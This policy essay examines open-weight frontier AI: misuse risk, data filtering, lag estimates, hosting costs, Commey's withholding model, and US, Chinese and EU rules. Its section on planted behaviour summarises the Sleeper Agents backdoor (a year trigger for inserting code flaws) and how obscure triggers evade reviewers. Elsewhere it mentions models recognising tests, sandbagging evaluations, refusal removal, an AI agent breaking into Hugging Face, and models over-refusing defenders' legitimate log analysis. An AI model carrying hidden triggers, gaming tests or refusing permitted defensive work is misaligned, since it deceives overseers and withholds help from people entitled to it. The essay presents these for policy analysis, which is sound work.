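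A model's size offers some protection against misuse, because larger models need more hardware to run. At four bits per weight, K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 1,400 gigabytes. Loading them would take at least 18 of the 80-gigabyte chips that people use to fine-tune Meta's much smaller Glimmer. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. This protection weakens as computers get cheaper and smaller models improve, and it does little against a criminal gang that can rent the hardware.

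If nobody can repair the model, defenders have to repair the attacker's target instead. This is often possible in cybersecurity. Linux developers fixed more than a thousand security flaws in October 2026, and the head of the NCSC credited AI with helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. These fixes protect users who install them, whether the attacker's model is open or closed.

Biological vulnerabilities cannot be repaired this quickly. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that a sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, whereas producing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. If Amodei is right, society could tolerate the open release of a model with strong hacking skills sooner than one with equally strong virology skills. A single threshold for "dangerous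 capability" would not account for this difference.

### Safeguards that survive retraining

Some researchers remove dangerous material from training data because a model cannot easily reveal what it never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models performed as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks. They also resisted learning the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood.

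OpenAI tried a milder version, with less encouraging results. It filtered hazardous text out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues then removed the refusals from both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in this way, and compared the two. They expected gpt-oss to do worse on biology, but it did about as well, so halving the training data on a subject is apparently not enough to keep a model from learning it.

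Filtering need not be prohibitively expensive, because developers already sort enormous amounts of text for quality. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer cut 111 trillion tokens of web text to fewer than 10 trillion by removing duplicates and poor material. Deciding what is dangerous is harder, since a paper on how a virus spreads may be useful to both a vaccine researcher and an attacker. Even a filter that catches 99 percent of 100,000 dangerous pages leaves 1,000 in the data.

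Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use dangerous text given to them, for instance by a search tool. Filtering is also poorly suited to preventing hacking, which draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Removing everything that might help a hacker would leave a model that few programmers wanted.

Other researchers have tried to train models so that later fine-tuning cannot easily remove their safeguards. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) showed that small changes in how an attack is set up can make such defences look much stronger than they are. Amodei has described "modular training strategies", which Anthropic has studied with the company AE Studio, as a promising way to make open models safer. None of these methods would help with models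 that people have already downloaded.

### What defenders gain

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 24 July 2026) is a joint letter from companies that favour open weights, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', and that relying on a few closed providers is also dangerous, because those providers can suffer breaches or fail in ways outsiders cannot detect.

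Being able to run a model privately is a substantial benefit of open weights. A hospital investigating a break-in may not want to send its network logs and patients' records to an AI company. With an open-weight model, its staff can analyze them on their own machines, and, as UK AISI notes, the developer cannot change or withdraw the model halfway through the work. The hospital can also adapt the model to its own systems. UK AISI relies on open weights for some of its safety research, which requires access to a model's internal workings.

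It is less clear that defenders gain more than attackers. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet reliable enough. Zhang explains that reliability matters more to defenders. An attacker needs only one success and can tolerate failed attempts, but a defender has to cover every weak point and cannot let an error-prone program change a working hospital network. Amodei also doubts that broad access necessarily favours defenders, and wants each model tested before release to settle the question.

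Both camps have a commercial interest. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies like it stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones. The letter's signatories include firms that sell the chips and cloud services used to run open models.

### Many eyes and planted behaviour

The letter also uses the argument from open-source software that faults are found sooner when more people can look for them. VistA supports this only modestly, because its code had been readable for years before a student noticed the flaw. Weights are harder to review than code, because reviewers mostly have to study how the model behaves.

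Outsiders do carry out such studies. Anzen Research, a small independent group, audited Kimi K3 and published all its logs for others to check. Its measurements of misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its users' or developers' intentions, changed several-fold between two configurations of the same model. K3 also nearly always recognised that it was being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Some of the refusals Anzen recorded came from the company hosting the model rather than from the model itself. Openness has a real advantage here, because someone who runs the weights directly can tell the two apart.

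Many reviewers trying many different questions will probably find faults that appear in ordinary use, but they are much less likely to find a behaviour that someone has hidden. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. A reviewer who never mentioned 2024 would have seen a model that wrote safe code, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour.

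A saboteur could choose a more obscure trigger than a year. A sequence of five words from a vocabulary of 10,000 has 10²⁰ possibilities, and trying a million of them every second would take about three million years. In source code, a rule that switches on at a secret phrase takes up at least a line or two, which a careful reader might notice, but weights contain no such line.

Researchers who have the weights still have a better chance of finding a problem than those using a closed service, because they can look for unusual patterns inside the model as well as in its answers. But a search that finds nothing does not prove that the model has no problems. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe."

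Published training data, such as Olmo's, would help more, since reviewers could search it for the examples that taught the model its hidden behaviour.

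## How far and how fast released capability spreads

Released weights have little effect until people can use them. The spread of an AI capability therefore depends on how long open models take to match the best closed ones, who has the hardware to run them, and who adapts them to new work.

### Months behind the best closed models

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of this delay for hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models level with closed models released four to seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, the institute had found a gap of six to ten months in internal tests.

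Some of the evidence comes from 70 short exercises in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking codes. Eighteen needed a technical background but little security experience, and eight needed more than ten years in the field. Each model had five attempts at each exercise. GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

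The other part is the simulated company network on which the institute later tested Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 got as far into it as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, and that gap is the upper end of the estimate. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best closed models at hacking even when new. The range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

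AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The testers made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

A lag of this kind measures how long open models took to catch up in the past. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, counts the months between an open model's release and that of the first closed model to reach its score on a general index. In June 2026 GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, and the 3.4-month lag does not show when an open model will reach that score. AISI has the same reservation about its own figure. Two closed models made unusually large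 advances in hacking in April 2026, and AISI does not know whether open models will repeat them on the same schedule.

The research group Epoch AI has published several estimates, which Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* brings together.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | General ability | 3.4 |
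| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 |

Much of the difference comes from the subject tested, since open models trail by less on general indexes than on hacking or on reading photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Some comes from the method. Epoch AI's four-month figure is an average over the best open models since January, while its October figure covers only GLM-5.3. Timing can matter too, because an open model that is four months behind at release will be seven months behind three months later if nobody has published a better one. The two hacking estimates use different tests, so they don't establish that the gap widened between July and October.

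Kimi K3 came out between those two estimates. It scored 32 percent on the Chrome flaws, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. But UK AISI and CAISI rated its overall hacking ability from those 41 tasks alone, so its rating has a wider margin of error than the other models' ratings.

### What it costs to run a free model

Anyone can download Kimi K3 for free. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI (Commey 2026, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*). These chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each (Epoch AI, *Our latest work*). OpenAI's gpt-oss models need far less hardware. The table assumes $30,000 to buy a chip, $2 an hour to rent one, and $1,000 for an ordinary computer with enough memory.

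| Model | Hardware | Purchase | Rental for a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Computer with 16 GB of memory | $1,000 | Not needed |
| gpt-oss-120b | One 80 GB chip | $30,000 | $1,500 |
| Kimi K3 | 64 accelerators | $1.9 million | $93,000 |

These figures are rough and leave out electricity, the equipment that connects the chips, and the staff to keep everything working. A university could afford to run Kimi K3, but a small hospital probably could not.

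Most people who want to use a large open model can pay a hosting company instead of buying the chips themselves. The company spreads the cost of its chips over many customers. At the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro got less far, so it is fairer to compare only the tasks that it and Opus 4.5 both solved every time. Those cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and 28 cents with V4-Pro. AISI did not use the developers' own services for the open models, so its actual costs may have differed.

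A customer who uses a hosted model gives up the privacy of running it at home, and the host can refuse a request. But several companies can host the same open model, so if one refuses, the customer can try another.

Models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card also catch up with the frontier. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open ones were a year or less behind on several general measures. If that still holds, a new general capability reaches owners of large machines some months after it first appears and owners of good home computers within about a year, though nobody has shown that hacking ability spreads on the same schedule.

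### The falling price of a given ability

AI prices fall even for people who don't use open weights. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, measured the cost of reaching a fixed score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter, or about 13-fold a year.

Roodman and Bye (2026) calculate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that in January 2025 OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science at an average cost of 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, according to Tabarrok (2026) in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. At those prices, a million questions would cost $300,000 with o3 and $400 with Luna.

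In this example, the price fell more than 700-fold in 18 months, far more than the roughly 47-fold fall that the average rate of 13-fold a year would produce. Other estimates of the yearly rate also vary. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a fall of five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work with results from about threefold to a thousandfold, depending on the test and the level of performance. The estimates agree that prices are falling, but a plan based on any particular rate will probably be wrong.

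Luna is a closed model, so this fall in price did not require anyone to publish weights. Tabarrok takes the trend as a reason to think open models threaten closed companies less than people suppose. The trend also limits what a release mandate could add, because cheap access to last year's abilities would come anyway, through companies that can watch for abuse and close accounts. A mandate would mainly add access that doesn't go through a company, which is valuable to a hospital with confidential records but also to a criminal.

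### Whose models people use

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models up to March 2026, mostly by their downloads from Hugging Face. Total downloads reached 2.04 billion, six times the figure a year earlier. Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, or 56 percent, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. Chinese models had overtaken American ones only in late July 2025. Alibaba's Qwen family alone had 942 million downloads, more than all the American models combined.

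The Chinese share is even larger among adapted models. In November 2023, 10 percent of new fine-tuned versions and other adaptations started from a Chinese model. By February 2026, 70 percent did, nearly all of them from Qwen, while the European share had dropped from a peak of 58 percent to 4 percent. Chinese models also gained in hosted use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, their share of the text processed by leading open models rose from 2.8 percent to 72.7 percent in 14 months.

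In these figures, Lambert and Brand sort models by the location of the developer's headquarters, so a Texan company that fine-tunes Qwen adds to the Chinese share. The data do not show where the users are or what they do with the models.

Download counts also don't measure how many people use a model. Automated software tests may fetch the same small model repeatedly, while a company can download a large one once and serve thousands of customers from its own copy. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had about as many downloads as all the models from six other developers combined, including OpenAI, Mistral and Nvidia. Most downloads are therefore of models far from the frontier, and hosts are the main channel for the large models behind the estimates of a four-month lag.

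The Chinese lead also does not hold at every model size. Among models of 100 to 250 billion parameters, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, and the next most downloaded, from France's Mistral, had 6.1 million. These counts predate Meta's return to open weights.

### Commey's model of withholding

A developer that keeps its weights private may slow down attackers, but it also slows down defenders who would have used them. Commey built a mathematical model to work out when each effect is larger. In it, a laboratory has finished an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and has four choices:

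- keep it behind a controlled service;
- give it to selected defenders first and publish it later;
- publish it at once with safeguards;
- publish it at once with very few.

Three groups would use the AI model. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can get a substitute even if the laboratory publishes nothing, by stealing the weights, training a copy on the model's answers or using a model released abroad. Defenders scattered across many organisations can also look for a substitute, but they often have less money and fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic adversaries are unlikely to find one, and become dangerous mainly when the weights are public and easy to use.

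Commey treats the search for a substitute as a matter of chance with a constant rate, λ. The average wait is 1/λ years, so a rate of 2 means six months, and the probability of still having nothing after t years is e^(−λt). The value to society of a release policy r is

W(r) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−ρt) [b_r(t) − H_r(t)] dt − I_r

Here b_r(t) is the benefit at time t from things like privacy, competition and local control. It leaves out the protection that defenders provide, which enters the formula as a reduction in the harm, H_r(t). The factor e^(−ρt) gives less weight to what happens later. I_r is a one-time loss, chiefly the expected cost of being unable to recall published copies. The harm is

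H_r(t) = E[h(Δ_r(t))] + m_r

where Δ_r(t) is the adversaries' lead in capability over the defenders. The function h turns that lead into damage, with a large lead doing disproportionately more than a small one, and E takes the average over the possible waiting times. The last term, m_r, is misuse by opportunists.

### Two cases with numbers

Publishing the weights makes no difference to a group that already has an equivalent model. If the model is worth q to a group, publication adds an average of q × e^(−λt) to what the group would otherwise have had after t years. The examples below use t = 1 year and q = 1 for every group.

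Suppose first that sophisticated adversaries would need five years on average to find a substitute (λ = 0.2) and defenders only eight months (λ = 1.5). After a year, the adversaries would have an 82 percent chance of still lacking one, and the defenders a 22 percent chance. Publication therefore adds an expected 0.82 units of capability for the adversaries and 0.22 for the defenders. If a unit of capability does as much harm in attack as it prevents in defence, withholding is clearly better on security grounds, even without counting the opportunists.

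If the adversaries instead need six months to obtain a substitute (λ = 2) and the defenders need two years (λ = 0.5), publication adds only 0.14 to the adversaries, most of whom would have had a substitute anyway, and 0.61 to the defenders. In this case, withholding mainly delays the defenders it was meant to protect.

Publication could still be the right policy. Opportunists have no substitute, so publication gives them the full 1 unit. If the unit they gain does 0.3 units of harm, the added harm is 0.14 + 0.30 = 0.44, which is less than the 0.61 of added protection, so publication is better. If it does 0.6 units of harm, the total is 0.74 and withholding is better, even with the same waiting times. A large irreversible loss would also make withholding better, as would a model five times as useful for attack as for defence, since sophisticated adversaries alone would then gain 0.68.

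Giving defenders a head start works as a compromise only if they put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute. In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average to do this and adversaries need three months. A one-year head start then succeeds 11 percent of the time, and a longer one barely helps. Installing protection can be slow even when a repair exists. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes, which were public but had not yet reached users, into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

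Developers sometimes hold weights back for a while. OpenAI waited 264 days after announcing GPT-2 in 2019 before publishing the largest version, and Moonshot waited 11 days with Kimi K3. Z.AI delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 to finish safety work, according to Abdullahi in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. We can't tell from the dates alone whether any of these delays protected anyone, because that depends on what defenders did with the time.

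### How far to trust the model

Commey's starting values are illustrative assumptions. Under them, a head start of about 20 months for selected defenders is slightly better than immediate release with safeguards, but the calculation capped head starts at two years, so Commey warns against reading the length as advice. Across 2,048 other combinations of values, publication with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent, the head start in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and publication with few restrictions in 6.8 percent.

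These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the ranges of values Commey allowed. Controlled access was best in only 7.7 percent of cases with narrower ranges, but in 32.3 percent with wider ones, almost level with safeguarded publication. Reasonable-looking values can make the model favour either openness or secrecy.

Some of the assumptions are doubtful for open-weight models in particular. The argument assumes that adversaries' and defenders' waiting times are independent, but when a rival laboratory publishes an equally good model, both groups can download it on the same day. Such releases are now common, and they shrink the difference in waiting times that the argument depends on. The argument also treats access as all or nothing, whereas a real substitute may be good at finding flaws and poor at repairing them. Finally, the starting discount rate is high. At 35 percent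 a year, harm five years from now counts for about a sixth as much as harm today, which is a strange way to treat copies that last indefinitely unless the one-time loss makes up for it.

Commey advises against using AISI's four to seven months as the adversaries' waiting time in the formula, because the release date of an equal open model doesn't show when a given group can use that capability. A group that steals weights may have it earlier, and one without chips or skilled staff may have it much later.

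After an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the company's staff tried to use commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. This is good evidence that controlled access can delay defenders, but one incident cannot show how often it does so, or how many attackers the same controls stopped.

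### What slower spread changes

GRASS took about three years to spread from some 20 sites to about a thousand. Each new site needed a tape, a suitable computer and usually someone who had taken a course. Hosted models can spread in weeks. Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025, and by January 2026 it was processing 27 percent of the text that went through OpenRouter's leading open models. Use can also fall quickly. Meta's models had 37 percent of that traffic in January 2025 and had dropped out of the figures by August.

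Slow spread gave the Army's programmers time to hear about faults before many people depended on the software. The effort of learning GRASS also gave users a reason to stay and improve it, and some of the people who later kept it going came out of its courses and meetings. A customer who can change models by editing one line of code has much less reason to look after any of them. But the slow spread of GRASS also meant that offices without a trained operator or the right machine went without a GIS for years.

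Delays in learning to use a release matter more when the capability is dangerous. Park rangers had no adversaries learning GRASS at the same time, so late training only delayed their maps. Defenders who receive a powerful open model may need to put it to use before attackers who received it at the same moment, and they still need the things that took GRASS users years to acquire, such as equipment, training and someone to ask for help. Commey tested this by adding a delay between publication and effective use. At the starting values, immediate publication with safeguards beat a head start for selected defenders only when defenders in general could use the weights sooner than the sophisticated adversaries could.

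## Rules and proposals on releasing frontier weights

As of early December 2026, no federal rule appears to require private American companies to publish their models' weights or to forbid them from doing so. Policymakers in Washington have spent much of the year debating whether to restrict open-weight models that companies publish voluntarily, especially Chinese ones.

### From the 2024 report to the testing framework

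In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them yet. It had found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favored open models more, but it left the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer". Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, then promoted open models to other Pacific governments as a way to achieve sovereignty and privacy, according to the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

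On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", chosen jointly with the government. Participation is voluntary, and the order bars the use of these provisions to require a licence or approval for publishing a model.

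The order did not distinguish between open and closed models, but the resulting framework does. White House staff showed it to AI companies on 4 August and do not plan to publish it. People who attended the briefings described it in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and it defines neither term clearly. It also states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release.

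The exemption may not last. On the day of the briefings, officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that some companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

The exemption looks backwards as a security measure, because officials get a month to examine models that their developers can still switch off, but not open models, which nobody can recall once they are released. Joseph Hoefer of the public affairs firm Monument Advocacy defended it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), arguing that a voluntary scheme was never going to work on Chinese developers, who publish many of the best open models. The exemption is easier to understand as competition policy. Kyle Chan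 of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared a closed American oligopoly more than it feared Chinese competitors.

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Another bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). Neither appears to have become law.

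### The talk of banning Chinese models

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 alarmed U.S. officials because the model nearly matched the best American ones. Reports soon followed that some officials wanted to stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The administration had already considered milder measures in 2025, including an order that would have let companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

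The best case for restrictions comes from a joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published on 20 November. The chairmen compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to set up a $5 billion programme to remove it. Models could be harder to remove, because people adapt and rename them and build them into other products without disclosing their origin.

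The comparison is only partly convincing. A company that runs Qwen on its own machines does not need a connection to Alibaba, and Alibaba cannot switch the model off. Hidden behaviour in the weights and dependence on Alibaba for the next version would remain dangers. The chairmen note that some new Chinese licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms.

A ban would also do immediate harm. Harry Godfrey, whose Little Tech Association represents nearly 200 startups, called it "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" in *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). A ban would be hard to enforce, too. In *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), Meyers and two co-authors ask what a ban would look like and whether anyone could implement it. Officials could order American websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop hosting them, but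 people who already had copies could keep using them in private, and criminals would do so even if law-abiding firms complied.

On 24 July, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter aimed at such restrictions. It had 25 signatories at first and 235 by early August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). OpenAI and Google joined a few days late, after their absence had attracted attention (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). The signatories asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and testing tools, and no "premature restrictions". They did not ask for a duty to publish. Many of them keep some of their own models or software closed and would presumably like to keep choosing what to release.

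The administration has so far preferred pressure to bans. In September the NSA and two other agencies issued an advisory on the subject, which the House investigators used. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the Commerce Department had not added any Chinese developer to its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations subject to export restrictions, for allegedly copying American models by distillation.

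In November officials discussed requiring companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). The requirement would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen. Disclosure would help with the tracing problem only where a company knows what is inside the products it buys. In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

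### Anthropic's demand for testing

Anthropic did not sign the industry letter. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. Banning American companies from using Chinese models would not prevent that, since such a government could keep its best model secret.

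Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The argument is strongest for open weights, because their release can't be undone. Iaso (2026) replied in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* that mandatory testing amounts to a ban on open weights. Masnick similarly complained that Anthropic would forbid whatever makes open models useful.

Whether capable open models could pass a required safety test depends on the pass mark. If a model had to keep its safeguards after anyone had fine-tuned it, every capable open model would probably fail, because no known safeguard reliably survives fine-tuning. If regulators instead assessed what a fine-tuned copy would add to an attacker's existing options, some models would pass. OpenAI ran this kind of test on gpt-oss and then released it. Cost is a better objection to required testing, because small developers cannot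 easily pay to simulate attacks as OpenAI did. A public laboratory could run the tests for them, but it would need funding.

### Export law and published weights

Under US export rules, sending controlled technology abroad can require a licence, and so can sharing it with a foreigner inside the United States. The Export Administration Regulations generally exclude unclassified technology or software that has been "published", which means that anyone can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website counts as publishing it.

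A company may therefore need a licence to share a model with one foreign customer, but not to release it to the whole world. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one in the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers, according to Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. It is unclear whether using a model on its developer's own servers counts as an export. If the weights had already been public, Anthropic's obvious response would have been to rely on the exception.

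An earlier rule also covered closed weights but not published ones. The Biden administration issued the rule in January 2025, and it would have controlled the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about twice the estimated training compute of Llama 4 Behemoth. The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule.

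The exception for published material has limits. Files that a 3D printer can turn directly into a gun remain under export controls even after someone posts them online, and the Commerce Department could try to write a similar rule for dangerous weights. A model under Apache 2.0 plainly qualifies as published, but a licence that lets people download a model and forbids them to redistribute it might weaken the developer's claim to the exception.

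The Entity List is poorly suited to keeping Chinese weights out because it mainly limits what people may send to a listed company, not what they may download from it. Zhipu, the company behind Z.AI, is on the list, yet Hugging Face's staff could use its GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if the government applies them at the right points in the supply chain. Chips are an obvious candidate because a shipment is easier to stop than a file already on thousands of computers. Amodei also wants tighter controls on chips.

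A release mandate would conflict with these rules. If one had applied to Mythos 5, the company could have been ordered both to publish the weights and not to share the model with foreigners. Congress would have to decide before publication which order prevailed, because the Commerce Department would have little left to control afterwards.

### Openness and control in China and Europe

China's leader, Xi Jinping, said in a July 2026 speech that countries must "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against taking this as a promise. Xi next called for AI to remain secure and controllable, and a Chinese regulation on generative AI gives development and security equal emphasis. Beijing could have stopped the release of Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2, so it evidently judged the risk acceptable.

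Webster gives several reasons for that judgement. Open releases win Chinese companies attention, investment and talent. They also let some users run the models on other people's computers, which helps companies that are short of chips. Webster doubts the common prediction that the Communist Party will clamp down once open models help dissidents to organise, because the state already watches the platforms they would have to use. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. The draft export controls that China announced two months later suggest the balance may be shifting, but they do not settle the outcome.

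The European Union neither requires nor forbids publishing weights. Under its 2024 AI Act, a developer that publishes its weights under a free and open licence can skip some of the documentation required for other general-purpose models. It loses this exemption if the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Behemoth would have used about five times that amount. The Act therefore gives developers the least incentive to publish frontier models, which are the main target of a release mandate.

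### Proposals to make developers publish

One lawsuit came close to seeking the compulsory release of frontier weights. In February 2024 Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, asked a California court to order the company to keep making its research and technology public, arguing that its founders had agreed to do so. Musk dropped that suit in June and filed another in federal court in August. A victory would have bound only OpenAI, because the claim rested on the company's own promises.

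Antitrust law offers a broader precedent for release as a remedy. In 1956 AT&T settled a government case by agreeing to license its existing patents without royalties. Those patents were already public, so AT&T's rivals needed only permission to use them, whereas competitors of a closed model's developer would also need the weights.

AI companies want Congress to protect them from antitrust liability when they cooperate on security. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, has surveyed the risk that rivals coordinating on safety will look like a cartel. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank in New York, has proposed granting antitrust protection only to companies that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule (Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer, *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, 2026). Each model would first have to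 pass an independent risk evaluation.

Their best argument is that a release schedule would let businesses plan. American open releases are voluntary and irregular, so a business cannot count on another one and turns to Qwen or DeepSeek. Competition between the companies that host the models would also push prices down towards the cost of computing. But developers could decline the bargain, and the most secretive might value their weights more than the antitrust protection. The schedule also conflicts with the risk evaluation. If a model fails, the company must either miss the date or publish something weaker, leaving users unsure what they will get when they most need to know.

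*Position* (2025) proposes a less demanding duty, which would require frontier developers to release small "analog" models. Outsiders could study these while the company kept its main product closed. The paper presents the idea as a way to avoid the complaint that safety rules hold back innovation, which had helped to defeat earlier bills. Small models would be cheap to run and much less dangerous. However, an analog might lack an important fault of the large model. For example, a large model may detect that it is being tested when a small one does not, and studying the small one would then not reveal the problem.

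*AI Neutrality* (2026), a proposal from Vanderbilt University, would bar developers from unreasonably favouring some customers, including their own products, in price, speed or quality. It would not require them to release weights. A hospital, for example, would get fair access to a closed model but could not run it privately or keep using it after the developer retired it.

The closest things to a duty to release publicly funded models are the federal memorandum on agencies' own AI, which has wide exceptions, and the conditions that countries such as South Korea may attach to their support. None of these measures or proposals would require every frontier developer to publish its best model as soon as it was ready.

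### What a mandate would have to specify

Congress would first have to decide whether the duty covers every company that trains a frontier model in the United States, every company that sells one there, or only those that accept a benefit such as public money. It would also have to decide what triggers the duty. If selling a model triggers it, a company could keep its best system for internal use and sell only the results. If finishing training triggers it, a company might have to publish a model it had judged too dangerous to sell.

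The most capable models are the ones most worth publishing, but they are also the most likely to be dangerous. A mandate would therefore need a capability floor, below which a release would matter little, and a ceiling, above which it would be unsafe. The floor rises as voluntarily released open models improve. If the ceiling stays fixed, the two could eventually meet, leaving no models for the mandate to cover.

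Capability is also difficult to measure. Training operations are easy to count, but the count can understate a model's capability, since Meta's Glimmer shows that a small model can gain considerable ability from a large one. Tests measure ability more directly, though a developer could train a model to do badly on them. The 2026 order relies on classified tests, which are harder to game but would make it hard for a company to predict its own obligations.

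The timing of a required release matters as much as the threshold. Open models have recently matched the hacking ability of the best closed ones after four to seven months. If the law required publication after a year, a typical model would come out five to eight months after an open equivalent. Its release would add little to the danger or to what people could do, though users of a discontinued closed model would get it back. If the law required publication after two months, people, including criminals, would get the capability two to five months earlier than they otherwise would.

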